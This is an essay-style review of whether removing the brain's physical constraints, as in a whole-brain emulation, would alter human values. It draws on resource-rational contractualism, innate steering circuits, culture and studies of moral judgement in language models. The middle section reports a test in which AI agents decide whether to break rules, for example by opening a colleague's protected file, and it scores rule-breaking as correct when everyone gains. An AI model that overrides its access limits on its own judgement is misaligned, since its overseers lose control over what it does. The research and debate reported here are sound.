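Compressing a variable is different. Suppose a brain represents cases by the kind of act and by how close the other person is to you, with a friend at 1 and a stranger at −1. Sharing with a friend and sharing with a stranger are then 2 apart. If a limit on activity halved the range of the closeness variable, the two cases would be only 1 apart, and fairness would extend to strangers more easily. Lifting the limit could move the two cases apart again.

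This possibility has some indirect support. Turning off weight decay in the network trained on nested brackets restored information that the penalty had compressed. Lu and colleagues' smoothness penalty, a spatial constraint, made a network's object-recognition errors more like people's. Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of constraint changes how a network compares moral cases.

### Moral rules as a way to save effort

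Another line of work explains moral judgement by people's limited resources for thinking. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that the ideal moral judgement is the one everybody affected would agree to after fair bargaining. People can rarely negotiate like that, so they use shortcuts, such as following a rule, weighing everybody's welfare or imagining how a negotiation would go.

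Levine and colleagues define the ideal using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product of their gains is zero. An equal split gives them $5 and $10, for a product of 50, which is the highest possible and probably fits most people's idea of fairness better.

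Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the idea to AI systems and write the choice among shortcuts as an objective:

expected product of everyone's gains − cost of the method.

They give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Suppose that on an ordinary night, enforcing the ban takes almost no effort and produces gains with a product of 9. Working out what the neighbours would agree to might raise the product to 10 but take effort equivalent to 4, so it is better to follow the rule. On New Year's Eve, when every neighbour has agreed to a party, the ban might produce only 2 and the agreement 20, so the extra effort is worthwhile.

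They also tested this trade-off in language models, using 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening the protected file of a colleague it couldn't reach. Models told to follow rules used few words and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Letting the models choose between the two methods gave results in between.

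The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what an ideal negotiation would produce. This favoured the models that simulated a negotiation. The experiment shows that models can match these answers more closely by using more effort, but not that human moral rules developed to save effort.

Levine and colleagues list limits on time, information, computation and social capital, but not on the material and energy needed for wiring and spikes. Physical constraints do restrict a brain's capacity, and so how much anyone can think through, as in Griffiths's account of human limitations. But goal-directed thought barely raises the brain's energy use, so deliberating for longer mainly takes more time.

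On this account, removing wiring and energy costs alone would change little. Running an emulation faster or enlarging it would matter more, because the emulation could then reason through cases it used to settle by rule. Levine, Franklin and colleagues see a similar ability in AI systems as an advantage. In an emulation, this ability might also change the person's character. Someone who never lies because judging each case takes too much effort might begin to find exceptions.

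Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining many ordinary moral judgements, including those about animals and people not yet born. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. If so, an emulation with more capacity would not necessarily rely less on its rules.

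### Innate drives and reward signals

Values may depend less on how the cortex generalizes than on signals from older parts of the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, develops this view in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and begins life with random connections, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering circuits, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes argues that some of these circuits also produce social drives that develop into compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

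If he is right, removing limits on wiring and energy would leave the main source of human values in place, because an accurate emulation would copy the steering circuits too. Copying errors would be a greater danger. For example, a model that left out the body's hormones might alter the drives even if it reproduced every connection.

Learned structure still matters in one part of this account, because the steering circuits have to respond to things a person has learned to recognize, such as a friend's disappointment. Genes cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent these things. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

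The separate and rotated codes show how the connection could fail. Let s₁ be 1 if someone is in pain and −1 if not, and let s₂ be 1 if that person is a friend and −1 if a rival. Suppose a steering circuit that produces compassion reads only the first neuron.

| Situation | First neuron, separate code | First neuron, rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Friend in pain | 2 | 2.83 |
| Rival in pain | 2 | 1.41 |
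| Friend not in pain | 0 | 1.41 |
| Rival not in pain | 0 | 0 |

With the separate code, the circuit responds to anyone in pain. If lifting an energy limit caused later learning to rotate the code, and the circuit's connections did not adapt, the circuit would respond as strongly to a contented friend as to a suffering rival. This is conjecture, and both conditions are assumptions.

Energy costs might also affect how neurons represent reward. In *Metabolic cost as an organizing principle for cooperative learning*, Balduzzi, Ortega and Besserve (2012) analysed simplified neurons that seek reward under a metabolic cost. The cost made the information in a neuron's output match its expected reward. If real neurons work this way, removing the cost could make their signals a poorer guide to reward. The cooperation in the title is among neurons, not people.

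Reward signals may not account for everything people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) accepts that people evaluate experiences as good or bad, but argues that values also form a hierarchy, which a single reward score cannot represent. If so, people's drives could stay the same while the relations among their learned values changed.

### Culture and experience

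People raised in different cultures have brains with similar physical constraints, yet they often disagree about right and wrong. Wynn and colleagues cite the Moral Machine, a large online study of dilemmas involving self-driving cars, as evidence that moral judgements vary considerably across cultures and individuals. Physical constraints therefore explain moral differences poorly, though they could help explain what people have in common.

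If values come mainly from culture and experience, an emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, because it would have what that person had learned. Removing physical constraints would then matter less than the emulation's later experience. Varma and colleagues' networks lost their general rule for clock arithmetic when further training covered only a small set of sums. Something similar might happen to an emulation that spent many subjective years on one narrow job, even if all its physical constraints remained.

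### Moral judgement in language models

Large language models train without penalties on wiring length or firing, so they offer a rough test of whether human-like moral judgement requires such penalties. Their judgements often resemble people's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, larger models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas agree closely with people's overall preferences. But where people lean towards one option, a model may choose it almost every time. How closely models match people also depends on the language in which the question is asked.

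A high correlation can hide such differences. If people rate three actions 20, 50 and 80 on average, and a model rates them 44, 50 and 56, the correlation is perfect even though the worst and best actions are 60 points apart for people and only 12 for the model. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the models' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's but covered a much narrower range.

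The same work compared how people and five models judged whistleblowers. The models' judgements of character broadly matched people's, but the models described the whistleblowers as more helpful and less hostile than people did. Competitive motives also affected judgements of character less in four of the five models than in people. If models and people reach the same judgement for different reasons, they may disagree about a new case in which those reasons support different judgements.

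*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested new cases more directly by rewording moral scenarios. People's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at only 0.54. The models' ratings changed much less, and they agreed with people considerably less on the reworded scenarios. The models therefore matched people on familiar wording but differed from them in which cases they treated as alike.

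Emotional context can also change a model's answers. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding positive emotions to a scenario made models judge actions more acceptable, and negative emotions had the opposite effect. The changes reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, and more capable models were less susceptible. People's feelings also guide their judgements, so this sensitivity alone doesn't make the models less human-like.

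Studies disagree on whether larger models' moral values are closer to people's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite when it compared several companies' models with a representative sample of adults in the United States. The differences varied by company, which fits the idea that they come from the final stages of training, when developers adjust a model's answers to human preferences.

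Even a perfect match between the judgements of language models and people would not show that human values could have developed without physical constraints. Language models learn from text by people whose brains had those constraints, and their developers then train them further on human feedback. The match shows that a system can learn to reproduce many human judgements without the same constraints, but not that it values anything or would extend its judgements to new cases as people do.

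### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary a penalty on wiring or energy use and then measure values. The closest study is *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), which simulated the evolution of small networks that played repeated games against each other. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 6 points each and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Each network's chance of reproducing depended on its average score minus a penalty for its number of neurons.

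Some networks evolved to resemble "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move. Populations of networks with more neurons cooperated slightly less on average in the prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation varied more. McNally and colleagues attribute this variation to a cycle in which networks that remember past moves make cooperation worthwhile, unconditional cooperators then spread, and defectors exploit them.

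A penalty on neurons could help drive this cycle. With an illustrative penalty of 0.1 per neuron, a five-neuron network whose partners always cooperate scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. With the same partners, a network that has no neurons and always cooperates scores 6, so memory is a disadvantage until defectors return. McNally and colleagues' main experiments don't compare populations with and without the penalty, so they don't show how much it matters. The experiments also measured cooperation, which can come from self-interest as well as concern for fairness.

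Evolutionary models can instead impose a penalty for thinking. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* models agents that can act on intuition or accept a penalty to work out whether they will meet the same partner again. That penalty is closer to the limits Levine and colleagues discuss than to the resources an axon requires.

Wynn and colleagues tested the link between similarity and values in simple programs, and many experiments have tested whether physical penalties change a network's internal organization. The claims that these penalties change which moral cases seem alike, and that lifting them would change a person's values, are still conjecture.

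Researchers could test whether these constraints affect value judgements by training networks on people's ratings of some actions, with and without a penalty on wiring or activity, and comparing how the networks rate new actions. They could then remove the penalty, train the networks on unrelated tasks and repeat the comparison. They could attribute a shift in ratings to removing the penalty only if it exceeded the shift in control networks that kept it, since new learning alone can change a network's judgements.
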